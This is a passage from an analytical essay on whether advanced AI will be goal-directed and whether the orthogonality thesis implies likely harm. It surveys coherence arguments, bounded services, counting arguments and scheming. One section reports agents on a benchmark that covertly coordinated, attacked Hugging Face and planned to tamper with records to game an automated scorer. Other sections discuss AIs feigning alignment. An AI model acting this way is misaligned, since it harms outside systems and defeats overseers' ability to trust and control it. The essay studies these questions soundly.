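The three-goal world proves slightly less about Bostrom's own version, which covers all possible agents. The same things are normally possible in principle in every world, so if Bostrom is right, there is no world in which only three goals are possible. But someone who learned only that every important AI was an agent still wouldn't know whether he was right.

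The thesis helps the forecast a little. If people can give agents a wide range of goals, a firm that wants an agent to run its warehouse can probably get one, which removes one obstacle to a world full of agents. But possible minds also include ones whose goals drift at random, ones that take their goals from someone else, and ones with no goals. A forecaster needs premises about customers, developers and training methods to show that important AIs will be agents.

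### Demand for work without supervision

The simplest premise is that people will pay for agents. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, takes this argument seriously but doubts it settles the matter. People have goals and want machines that help achieve them. If the machine is much more intelligent than its operator, letting it make most of the decisions is probably most efficient. A system that searches for ways to reach an outcome may also find methods nobody had thought of, as the Go program AlphaGo did with a famous move in 2016. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gives the example of an AI working as a chief executive, which would have to choose between actions by their effects over years.

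Shah replies that the customer only needs the human and the machine together to reach the goal. A person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only as far ahead as that evening, so it would have no long-term goal. Shah doesn't claim that this would be safe, since a very powerful planner could do a lot of harm in a day. In the discussion of *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, he adds that having some chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less economically efficient. He concedes that developers might build such a system anyway, because they underestimated the danger or were in a race.

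The daily meeting also takes staff time. A firm whose AI plans for a month at a time avoids about twenty of these meetings, so competition should push firms to hand over longer tasks. But most customers want a task to end. Someone who pays an AI to file a tax return doesn't want it to keep pursuing goals about taxation after the return is filed.

### Training that rewards outcomes

AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?* mentions that training might also produce goal-directed systems that developers didn't intend. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high reward. If the reward depends on a result many steps away, such as working software, a program that plans ahead and finds a way round obstacles will usually score better. Ngo expects even stronger pressure to plan when agents train against one another, because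 each has to adapt its plans to opponents trying to spoil them.

However, a system can be good at what its training rewarded without having that as its goal. Ngo points out that insects maintain complicated societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, and that they needn't understand what those instincts achieve. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) likewise denies that reinforcement learning systems seek rewards. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the program, but the finished program may never represent that reward.

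Training on outcomes is a good reason to expect a system to plan within a task, but a weaker reason to expect it to have goals that outlast the task. Training usually proceeds in episodes with a fixed end. A system that learned to value some result might go on valuing it after the episode, because nothing in its training taught it to stop. But a system that spent one episode earning money for the next would collect little reward in the first, so training would weaken that habit.

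### Coherence arguments

Some writers have tried to argue that intelligence leads to agency without relying on premises about customers or training. They start from the fact that others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, cherries to apples and bananas to cherries, and will pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with a banana and pays for an apple, then for a cherry, then for a banana. It is back to a banana and has lost three pence, and a trader can repeat the cycle until it has no money left.

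John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles satisfy a few axioms, one of which rules out cycles like this, there is a utility function whose expected value the agent always maximises. The coherence argument is that a superintelligent AI wouldn't leave itself open to losses that even we could notice, so its preferences will be consistent. The conclusion is that it will maximise expected utility and therefore be a goal-directed agent.

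Shah rejects the last step, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Let $\pi(h)$ be the action that a system takes after a history $h$ of everything that has happened to it so far, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A robot that only twitches gets 1 point at every step. After 1,000 steps it has 1,000 points, the highest score any behaviour could get. By this measure the robot is a perfect maximiser, but nobody would say it was trying to achieve anything.

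The construction needs a small change if the robot's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose its battery lasts for ten steps. If it twitches throughout, it scores 10. If it instead spent the first step plugging itself in and then twitched for 999 steps, it would score 999. Twitching from the start would no longer be the best policy. We can fix this by giving the robot no further points once it has departed from $\pi$. Plugging itself in first would then score 0, and twitching throughout would again be the best policy.

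*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's objection to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts that the conclusion follows, but says the objection misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also grants that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, since the agent might prefer that history to all others, just as the fruit buyer may like trading in circles.

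One natural reply is that an AI that liked trading in circles would not survive training. If training grades later outcomes, strategies that waste money or energy and end up where they began will score poorly. This is a good reply, but it again assumes that training makes an AI care about outcomes. Given that assumption, we can use coherence arguments to infer something about how the AI will pursue outcomes, but not to show that it cares about them in the first place. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, and denies only that the mathematics proves it. If it did, safety would depend entirely on giving these agents good goals. If agency instead depends on developers' choices, they could also try to build something other than goal-directed agents.

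Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion against Shah. She describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that pressure towards coherence tends to make a somewhat goal-directed system more so. This would explain how a weak tendency left by training might grow, but the tendency has to be there already. It is also unclear why the pressure should always act in the same direction, since an agent with inconsistent values could, by those values, see either more or less consistency as an improvement. People seem to become more consistent as they notice their mistakes, which is some evidence for Grace's view, though they may have motives for making their preferences consistent that a machine would lack.

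*There are no coherence theorems* disputes that the theorems exist. It denies that anyone has proved that an agent must either act as an expected utility maximiser or be liable to choose strategies that are worse than others open to it. Part of the disagreement concerns completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference and yet not be indifferent. A critic in the essay's comments calls completeness quite reasonable and asks for a description of a powerful, economically useful system without it. If the essay is right, the argument for agency fails a step earlier, but Shah's objection applies either way, because it holds even for an agent that satisfies every axiom.

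### AI as bounded services

If mathematics doesn't force AI to be agentic, developers could build other kinds of systems. Drexler proposes treating advanced AI as a collection of services, with agents as one kind of product among many. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system whose task is to produce a limited result with limited resources and time. A superintelligent translator would qualify, even though translating well may require a detailed understanding of history, engineering and science.

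Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to support this proposal. If people can apply any level of intelligence to almost any goal, they can apply superhuman intelligence to small goals. Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given, and making it more intelligent would not necessarily have broadened that goal. Developers could train a service not to reason about anything outside its task, since doing so wastes computing time. Drexler applies the same argument to creating new services. Asking users what they want, choosing a system, supplying it with resources and checking its results are all tasks that end, so in his view a developer could automate them without building an agent with an open-ended goal.

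A machine with a narrow goal can still have large ambitions. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointing out, in about 1990, that a machine could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. This is why the definition of a service limits resources and time as well as results. The instruction "Play the best move you can find in ten seconds on this computer" leaves much less room for taking over resources than "play the best possible game".

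The weakest part of the proposal is its account of what people will want. Drexler argues that agents with general intelligence offer no compelling value over a good system of services. That may hold for the economy as a whole, but some individuals would pay a great deal for a machine that made them money by any means it could find. Drexler describes a similar danger, in which a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the money flowing into certain accounts might crash a power grid to profit from a bet on falling share prices. So he claims only that very capable AI can be developed without building harmful agents, not that nobody will build them.

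Later developments weakened another part of the picture. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* says the report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. The report neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's restatement of his view in light of language models, still treats general intelligence as something a flexible system of services can have. He could be right about this even if one model provides all the services. But when the same model can translate a sentence in a second or work on a problem for days, turning a service into an agent becomes much easier because nobody has to train a new system.

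### Ngo's six traits

The line between a service and an agent isn't sharp. Ngo offers a way to describe the cases in between by breaking goal-directed agency into six traits, each of which a system can have to varying degrees.

| Trait | What a system with the trait does | How a capable system might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model predicts everything except its own influence |
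| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system plans only how to split up a question |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | A system follows fixed rules, as people often do |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | A system cares only about events close at hand |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | Parts of the system pull in different directions |
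| Flexibility | Changes its plans as circumstances change | A system carries out its first plan well but can't rethink it |

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigation program has a little consequentialism, since it reroutes drivers around traffic. Ngo doesn't claim that the list is complete or precise. It is mainly useful for showing that whether a system is an agent may have no simple answer, because a system could be an excellent planner and have no goals that extend beyond the next hour.

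Ngo doubts that artificial general intelligence must have all six traits. He argues that training has to develop these abilities, and that high intelligence won't produce them by itself. His evidence includes Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find hard are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. If this pattern continues, scientific research may be easier to automate than wanting things, which comes so naturally to people that they hardly notice it. He also compares a language model with the human visual system, which is very useful but not very goal-directed in its own right.

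Ngo then gives reasons to expect agentic AI. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to act in an open-ended world. An AI may have to learn in the same way, and would then acquire agentic traits along with intelligence. If several kinds of training work, economic pressure will favour whichever produces the most useful systems, and those will probably be the most agentic ones. An AI that can modify itself also has a reason to become more agentic, since this would help it achieve its existing goals. Ngo leaves open which considerations will matter more, because that depends on which training methods turn out to work best.

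### The agents of July 2026

Developers have since shown that they can build very persistent agents and are willing to run them in large numbers. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of these took part in an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

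OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its records for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they believed were impossible. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One agent continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same, according to a log quoted in a Social Europe opinion piece.

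Armstrong's test for a goal looks for similar outcomes from different starting points. OpenAI accidentally ran a severe version of this test when it left the agents no legitimate way to pass. They tried several other methods, dropped some that weren't working, and continued for days, whereas a less persistent system would have reported that it couldn't do the task.

These agents rate highly on Ngo's scale for planning and flexibility. They also show some coherence as a group, since they divided up the work and gave one another assignments, though Wijk and colleagues report that they sometimes fell into conflict. Ngo suggested that AIs might have modest goals, like that of a person who wants a coffee. The person could order ten to be a little surer that one arrives, but hardly anyone would think of it, because the ordinary goal of getting a coffee comes with a sense of how much effort is appropriate.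 These agents, however, pursued an ordinary assignment far beyond any reasonable limit.

Social Europe notes that Anthropic also developed agents that broke into outside systems, and that the company blamed the agents' willingness to do harm in the "narrow pursuit of a task". According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside testing environments.

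These events make it hard to argue that advanced AI will consist only of tools that answer and stop. Their support for the forecast that most important AIs will be agents is less direct, because they don't show what share of AI work agents do. The ExploitGym agents also aren't a fair sample of commercial ones, since some ran on an unreleased model that Wijk and colleagues describe as highly persistent. We can't count the tens of thousands of agents that stayed out of the attack as examples of restraint, because most may never have found the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

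### Assigned tasks and final goals

The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, and persistence alone doesn't show what an agent pursues for its own sake. The ExploitGym agents may have had no aim beyond the task in front of them, or they may have had a goal that they would carry from one task to the next, such as getting high scores.

Some of the evidence favours the first explanation. When agents planned to tamper with the records of their own actions, the reasoning Wijk and colleagues saw was always about deceiving the automatic scorer, never people. Interest in Hugging Face also fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended and the break-in had yielded little that would help to fool the scorer, as we would expect if breaking in were an instrumental goal. The opinion piece in Social Europe likewise says the agents pursued the goals they were given. It blames training on narrow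 measures of success, and compares the result to a car with a fine engine and faulty brakes rather than one with "a mind of its own".

But some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to help others, and their reasoning showed a general inclination to help their peers. An agent that cared only about its own task wouldn't do this while it still had a chance of passing. Some of these agents had little working time left, and others believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have had nothing to lose, but that doesn't explain why they helped.

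The two explanations can also both be true, because an agent's final goal might be to complete whatever task it receives. Shah describes an assistant that switches from one goal to another as soon as its user does, because it was only ever directed at whatever the user wanted. That description doesn't quite fit the ExploitGym agents, which knew that they were exceeding what OpenAI wanted. Their behaviour fits the goal of getting a pass on the assigned task better than the goal of doing what the user wants.

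To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter could cancel an agent's task halfway through and assign an unrelated one. If the agent was pursuing only its current assignment, it should abandon the old task. If it secretly continues, it has a goal that its instructions don't control. The experimenter could also give the same model a thousand unrelated tasks and look for a result that it brings about every time, even when this makes it do worse at the task. A third experiment would separate the task from the score by letting the agent choose between solving a problem that nobody will mark and getting full marks for a problem it hasn't solved.

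The model's training history would also help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR, the organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants these investigations to answer. They include whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. If a training run rewarded agents for passing by any means, we could explain the July attack as a learned habit without supposing a lasting goal. If the same models pursued the same end across quite different settings, a lasting goal would be more likely. Until someone has done this work, we can treat the ExploitGym agents as good evidence that highly persistent AI exists, but we can't learn much from them about which final goals AI can have.

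### A test for hidden assumptions about agency

A reader can check whether an argument depends on an unstated premise about agency by applying it to the tool world, where people could build agents with almost any goal but build only tools such as translators and theorem provers. If all the argument's stated premises are true there but its conclusion is false, it is missing that premise.

Suppose someone argues, "Intelligence and goals are orthogonal, so a superintelligent AI will pursue whatever goal it happens to have, however strange." In the tool world the premise is true, but the superintelligent translator pursues nothing once it has finished the sentence, so the argument fails the test. We could repair the argument by adding that firms will want superintelligent machines to complete long projects alone, and that training them to do so will give them lasting goals. Both additions are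 false in the tool world, so that world is no longer a counterexample, and a critic can now dispute two factual claims. A common warning sign is an argument that uses the phrase "the AI's goal" before giving any reason to think the AI has one.

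## Checking the step from possible goals to likely harm

Even if we knew that an AI would be an agent with a lasting final goal, we couldn't infer from the orthogonality thesis how likely that goal was to be harmful. The thesis implies only that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. Some people conclude that a superintelligence will probably be bad for us, because almost any goal would be bad for us. To show that harm is probable, they also need evidence about how people will build AI and which goals their methods tend to produce.

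### Two imaginary training methods

Suppose engineers have two ways to train a superintelligent agent. Method A gives the agent benign goals 99 per cent of the time, and method B does so 0.1 per cent of the time. On rare occasions, either method can produce any goal. If a laboratory trained 1,000 agents with each method, it should expect about 990 benign agents from method A and one from method B.

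The orthogonality thesis is true whichever method people use, because both can produce highly intelligent agents with every kind of goal. Knowing that the thesis is true therefore can't help anyone guess whether real training is more like A or B. If developers use method A for a share $q$ of their agents and method B for the rest, the chance that an agent is benign is

$$P(\text{benign}) = 0.99q + 0.001(1-q)$$

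If they use each method half the time, the chance is about 50 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, they would have to use method A for about 96 per cent of their agents. Nobody could work out $q$ by thinking about which minds are possible.

Statistical independence between capability and goals doesn't show that harm is likely either. If each method succeeds equally often with modestly capable agents and superintelligent ones, capability and goals are independent whichever method everyone uses. But the world is fairly safe if everyone uses method A and very dangerous if everyone uses method B. Anyone who argues from independence to likely harm also needs a premise about how common harmful goals are among the AIs people build.

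Accepting the thesis can still make a person more worried, depending on what she believed before. Suppose she gives a 50 per cent chance to the view that high intelligence guarantees benign goals, 25 per cent to a world that uses only method A, and 25 per cent to one that uses only method B. Her overall chance of a benign superintelligence is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.99 + 0.25 \times 0.001 \approx 0.75$$

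If an argument for the thesis then convinces her, she has to give up the guarantee. She now gives the two remaining possibilities 50 per cent each, and her estimate of the chance of a benign superintelligence falls to about 50 per cent. The same argument doesn't change the estimate of someone who never believed in the guarantee.

### Three claims under one name

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) distinguishes three claims that people make in the name of orthogonality. The first is that almost any goal could be combined with high intelligence, so AI won't necessarily be friendly. A more ambitious claim is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, so we should be cautious. The most ambitious is that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and goals, so AI is almost certain to be incompatible with human life.

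The essay argues that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, use a "motte and bailey" argument. In such an argument, someone relies on an ambitious claim until a critic challenges it, and then defends a modest one as if it were the same. Here the modest claim is that unfriendly AI is possible. The essay raises the concern that confusing the two claims leads people to put more money and careers into AI safety than the evidence justifies.

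The essay's most ambitious claim, that disaster is nearly certain, adds two assumptions to the independence of intelligence and goals. The first is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human existence, and the second is that an AI's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals. Method A shows that independence without the second assumption is no reason for alarm.

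To show that the question is open, the essay describes ways in which intelligent AIs might turn out to have similar and fairly harmless goals. Nearly all developers want their AI to have goals that people find acceptable. If such goals are about as easy to instil as any others, most AIs will have them. Or designing a completely alien mind might be so difficult that people end up copying evolved brains, along with their motives. In both cases the paperclip maximiser would still be possible, but hardly anyone would build one. The essay doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. A commenter borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, which is that people could in principle give cars any goals, but this hardly helps to predict what goals cars will have.

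### The polls and the published passages

The evidence that people confuse these claims is thin. In the essay's first poll, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that the thesis implies no relationship between intelligence and final goals "or only an extremely weak relationship". But someone pointed out that respondents may have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither strictly implies the other, which is close to what Bostrom meant. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 people chose the correct answers, which were about theoretical possibility. But an early commenter on that poll said the statistical reading was clearly false, which probably discouraged others from choosing it.

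The polls therefore gave opposite results, and each has a flaw that could explain its result. They settled little, and the author guesses only that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists who know the thesis believe the statistical version. Another commenter notes that neither poll mentioned human programmers. A respondent could think that goals and intelligence are unrelated across all possible algorithms, but that the algorithms people choose to write will be very different from a random sample.

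The essay also criticizes several published passages, some more convincingly than others. Armstrong concluded that we "cannot rely on the agent being moral just because it is superintelligent". The essay objects that people rely on many things without certainty, so Armstrong's sentence naturally reads as a claim that AI is dangerous in practice. But "just because" means that Armstrong rejects only intelligence as a reason to trust an AI. He leaves open whether its training or record might be a better reason.

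In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that simple goals are easier to build in than human-like ones, and infers that, "absent a special effort", the first superintelligence may have a goal as simple as calculating the digits of pi. This claim about likelihood relies on his premise about engineering, not just on such goals being possible. The essay observes that in a similar remark in his 2012 paper, Bostrom is predicting a relationship between high intelligence and certain goals, so he can't also be asserting that there is none. His premise about engineering looks weaker now that developers make their most capable systems by training them on enormous amounts of human writing, since nobody knows how to make such a system care only about pi.

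The clearest error is in a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues on the cost-effectiveness of preparing for food catastrophes. They say that an AI's goals "are essentially arbitrary" and cite Bostrom, who said only that they could be. A less clear case is *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill writes that a self-improving AI's aims would "almost certainly" not be the same as humanity's. He is describing a scenario he associates with Bostrom's book, so he may not be asserting this himself. An AI could also have different aims from ours without being dangerous, for instance if its only goal were to prove a particular theorem and then shut down.

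The last example is a comment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He asks why we should believe "we will hit the target" when the target is a tiny part of an enormous space and we have no specific reason to expect a sample to come from it. Miles is giving a separate argument for expecting bad goals, so he isn't really misreading the orthogonality thesis.

### Counting possible goals

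Miles's question is an example of a counting argument. Few of the possible goals are safe, so unless we have a good reason to expect a safe one, we should expect an unsafe one. In general, the chance that an AI's goal is safe is the sum of the chances of each safe goal:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sum_{g\ \text{safe}} p(g)$$

Suppose there are a million possible goals and ten are safe. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of a safe one is 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.001 per cent. But if training has a 9.9 per cent chance of producing each of the ten safe goals, the chance of a safe one is 99 per cent, even though unsafe goals still outnumber safe ones by almost 100,000 to one. The chance of a safe goal therefore depends on how likely training is to produce each goal, not just on how many goals are safe.

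Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, uses counting in a more specific argument about scheming. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power for its own aims. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because behaving well until training ends is the best way to protect that goal. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, which is a reason to expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the argument, that there seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

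Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network overfits when it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A network has to follow a fairly specific rule to succeed on new examples, but one that overfits can do almost anything on them. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one. But trained networks usually do well on new examples.

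They illustrate this with an experiment in which a network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

The experimenters trained the network on only 992 problems. A huge number of ways to assign answers to sums match all 992, and hardly any of these get even half of the remaining sums right. The network learned to add, but if training had picked one of these assignments at random, the network would almost certainly have gotten most of the remaining sums wrong.

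Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that the useless networks can exist. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to fail on new data. These "poisoned" networks got almost everything right in training but did no better than chance afterwards. Many had numerical settings close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training kept missing the bad ones. This is a good analogy for how the orthogonality thesis could be true while harmful goals remained rare.

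### Which things to count

Belrose and Pope blame the counting argument's failure on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) explains the problem with this rule using a puzzle named after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Someone draws a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draws a line at random from one point on the edge to another. The puzzle is to find the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle.

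If we choose the two end points at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a random radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. Each method treats all its options equally, so we can't use indifference to choose between them. We need to know how someone actually draws the line. Similarly, we could count an AI's possible goals as sentences, as utility functions or as settings of a neural network, and might get a different proportion of safe goals each time.

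A critic in the discussion of that essay replies that the choice hardly matters here, because friendly goals will be a tiny fraction on almost any way of counting unless we build in a preference for friendliness. The essay's author answers that, of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, the vast majority would presumably produce one with no legs. Yet legs are common among clever animals because evolution favoured them. We don't know how hard it is to create a training process that favours sparing humans in the same way.

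By the end of this exchange, the author and the critic nearly agree. The author allows that counting should provide some evidence, though less the further it is from how people really train AI. The critic agrees that almost all of the task is finding out what training does. He illustrates this with numbers that he says are the first that came into his head. In his example, a random superintelligent network has an absurdly small chance of being friendly, training on human data might raise that to about 20 per cent, and further training might raise it to perhaps 50. If training can make that much difference, the original count has very little influence on the final estimate.

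### Is the parody fair?

Some defenders of counting say that Belrose and Pope should count the settings of the network's internal numbers that would produce each function, rather than the functions themselves, meaning complete lists of answers. A simple rule uses few of these numbers and leaves the rest free to take any value, so many settings produce it.

Imagine a toy network with 100 settings, each either 0 or 1. If the true rule for addition fixes 40 of them, the other 60 are free, so $2^{60}$ networks add correctly. If memorising the training examples fixes 80, the remaining 20 determine what the network does with new sums, so at most $2^{20}$ networks memorise. The networks that add then outnumber those that memorise by a factor of at least $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. With this way of counting, the argument correctly predicts that networks will learn to add, and the parody fails.

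According to a reply in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, this better count still favours harmful goals. A program made up of the instruction "pursue the goal stored here" and a storage space with random contents is simple to describe, but the random contents will rarely amount to being helpful. Training examples eliminated nearly all the wrong functions in the addition experiment, but they can't eliminate wrong goals if every capable agent, whatever its goal, gives the right answers during training to avoid being changed.

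This is the central point of the dispute, and it depends on timing. To scheme, a network must be able to understand its situation and deceive its trainers while training can still change its goals. If training has already given it decent goals by then, it may have nothing to hide. The reply concedes that counting is negligible evidence for doom if this kind of scheming is out of reach for other reasons. It also concedes that deception takes extra computation, because the system must keep track of both the truth and its story.

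Belrose and Pope also object that an AI may not have anything like a place where a goal is stored. They think an AI learns many habits that suit particular situations, and that its "goal" is just our summary of them. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many operating plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. If it considers enough plans, it may choose one in which staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate. It won't choose to blackmail the hospital's managers, because its scoring program learned from ordinary medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an exceptional score.

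The example shows that a system can search hard for a low score without becoming a schemer. It offers less reassurance that the system will do what people want, since a hospital that never operates fails patients who need surgery. Belrose and Pope say that training only needs to produce systems that behave well in all the situations they are likely to meet. But the argument for catastrophe is mostly about situations that training can't safely include, such as an AI's first real chance to overpower its developers.

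"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" puts the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one, so this figure needs its own support. The paper offers a few brief points about the biases of neural networks. One is that scheming seems to require long chains of reasoning, which would be hard for networks that work like collections of shallow ones. That point is weaker now than it was in early 2024, because many models write out their reasoning at length before acting and can use as many steps as they have room for. Critics of scheming arguments can fairly say that overfitting was once a frightening theoretical problem too. Defenders of those arguments answer that researchers spent years learning how to avoid overfitting, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming.

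### What Yudkowsky wanted the thesis for

The orthogonality thesis has so little to do with likelihood that its value is open to question. Belrose has called it trivial, false or meaningless, depending on how one reads it. *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* replies that it changed the mind of at least one important person, Yudkowsky. He once ran an organisation that aimed to create artificial general intelligence. He argued that a superintelligence would work out the meaning of life and achieve it, so the best way to improve the world was to build one as soon as possible. According to the essay, his later reasoning about orthogonality and related topics changed his mind.

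The example shows that the thesis can be useful to people who expect goodness to come with intelligence, but the thesis doesn't measure risk. A commenter on the essay says that the thesis is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1. Another points out that someone could even use it as a reason to press ahead. If an AI can have any goal, we "just" need to build one with a good goal, and the thesis doesn't imply that this is difficult. Arbital presents the thesis as an answer to both pessimistic and optimistic claims of inevitability. The thesis would be false, for example, if every AI were bound to end up pursuing only its own survival.

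Yudkowsky (2016) used the thesis in a larger argument when he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of four statements he denied. They were roughly these:

1. Intelligence can serve any compact goal, and AIs are "not automatically nice".
2. A paperclip maximiser would harm us without hating us, because it could use our atoms, and it would want resources and self-improvement.
3. AIs may gain capability very quickly or become far more capable than people.
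4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem, since AI isn't automatically nice, "by default does things we regard as harmful", and will have ways to gain great power.

Caplan (2016) accepted the first two statements but rejected the others. He called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since humans aren't automatically nice either. To make the conclusion follow, he said, Yudkowsky should replace his first premise with the claim that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Caplan found this plausible, but only because governments would deliberately make such AIs, and he thought the AIs no scarier than the un-nice governments we already have.

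Caplan has found a real gap. The conclusion is about what happens "by default", meaning usually, but neither orthogonality nor the behaviour of a paperclip maximiser shows that AIs will usually have goals like a paperclip maximiser's. In a comment under Caplan's reply, while discussing how fast AI might improve, Yudkowsky agreed that "only probabilities matter". He then asked whether Caplan thought an AI as un-nice as a paperclip maximiser was improbable unless a government made one on purpose. The orthogonality thesis doesn't answer that question, which is the right one to ask.

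Yudkowsky also gave other arguments, which critics sometimes leave out when they quote the four statements. He compared superhuman AI to a rocket, whose parts are under far more strain than a bridge's, because methods that work for weaker AI may fail. He compared it to a Neptune probe, because nobody could reach it to make repairs after a serious enough failure, and to cryptography, because an AI with the wrong goal might search intelligently for flaws in every safeguard. He also thought developers' immediate incentives would not make them prepare for these problems. These arguments are reasons to think that getting an AI's goals right is difficult and that mistakes could be hard to correct, but we can't infer from them how often developers will fail.

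### An argument for catastrophe, premise by premise

An argument for catastrophic risk that includes the missing steps needs at least the seven premises below. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | What the orthogonality thesis contributes | A reason someone might doubt the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will build AI far more capable than they are | Nothing | Progress stalls, or governments stop it |
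| 2. Some of it will be agents with lasting final goals | Nothing | People build bounded services, or agents that care only about the current task |
| 3. High intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals | The whole premise | Moral knowledge might motivate every mind that has it |
| 4. At least one such agent will probably have a goal that its developers didn't intend and that leaves out human welfare | Only that such an agent is possible | Training may work more like method A |
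| 5. That agent would have reason to seek resources and avoid correction | Nothing; this is instrumental convergence | Its goal may be modest or easy to satisfy |
| 6. It would succeed, despite resistance from people and other AIs | Nothing | AI may improve slowly enough for people to catch and correct mistakes |
| 7. Its success would kill people on a vast scale or permanently take away their control of the future | Nothing | It may need few resources, or find them away from Earth |

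Premise 3 follows from premise 4, because an intelligent agent with a bad goal shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee a good one. Premise 3 is still worth stating separately because someone who thinks intelligence guarantees good goals will reject premise 4 without looking at any facts about training. The thesis rules out that reason for rejecting premise 4, but it doesn't rule out the weaker view that intelligence makes good goals more likely. Anyone who holds this weaker view should lower their estimate of how likely premise 4 is to be true.

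Some invented numbers show how much each part can matter. Suppose someone gives premise 3 a 90 per cent chance, premise 4 a 50 per cent chance if premise 3 is true, and all the other premises together a 40 per cent chance. The argument then gives

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.18$$

A perfect proof of the orthogonality thesis would raise this figure from 18 to 20 per cent, while evidence that moved premise 4 from 50 to 90 per cent would raise it to about 32. This is why the most important disagreements are now about what training does to an AI's goals. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says their central thesis is that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones. That is a version of premise 4, and people can dispute it while fully accepting the orthogonality thesis.

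Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. One commenter under Caplan's reply gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements a 50 per cent chance, got about 6 per cent, and concluded that we probably have nothing to worry about. But the statements aren't independent, because the last is a conclusion from the other three and becomes more likely if they are true. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster. It omits Caplan's own example, in which a government deliberately gives an AI harmful goals, so premise 4, which concerns unintended goals, doesn't apply. Even if the figure were right, most people would worry about a 6 per cent chance of losing everything.

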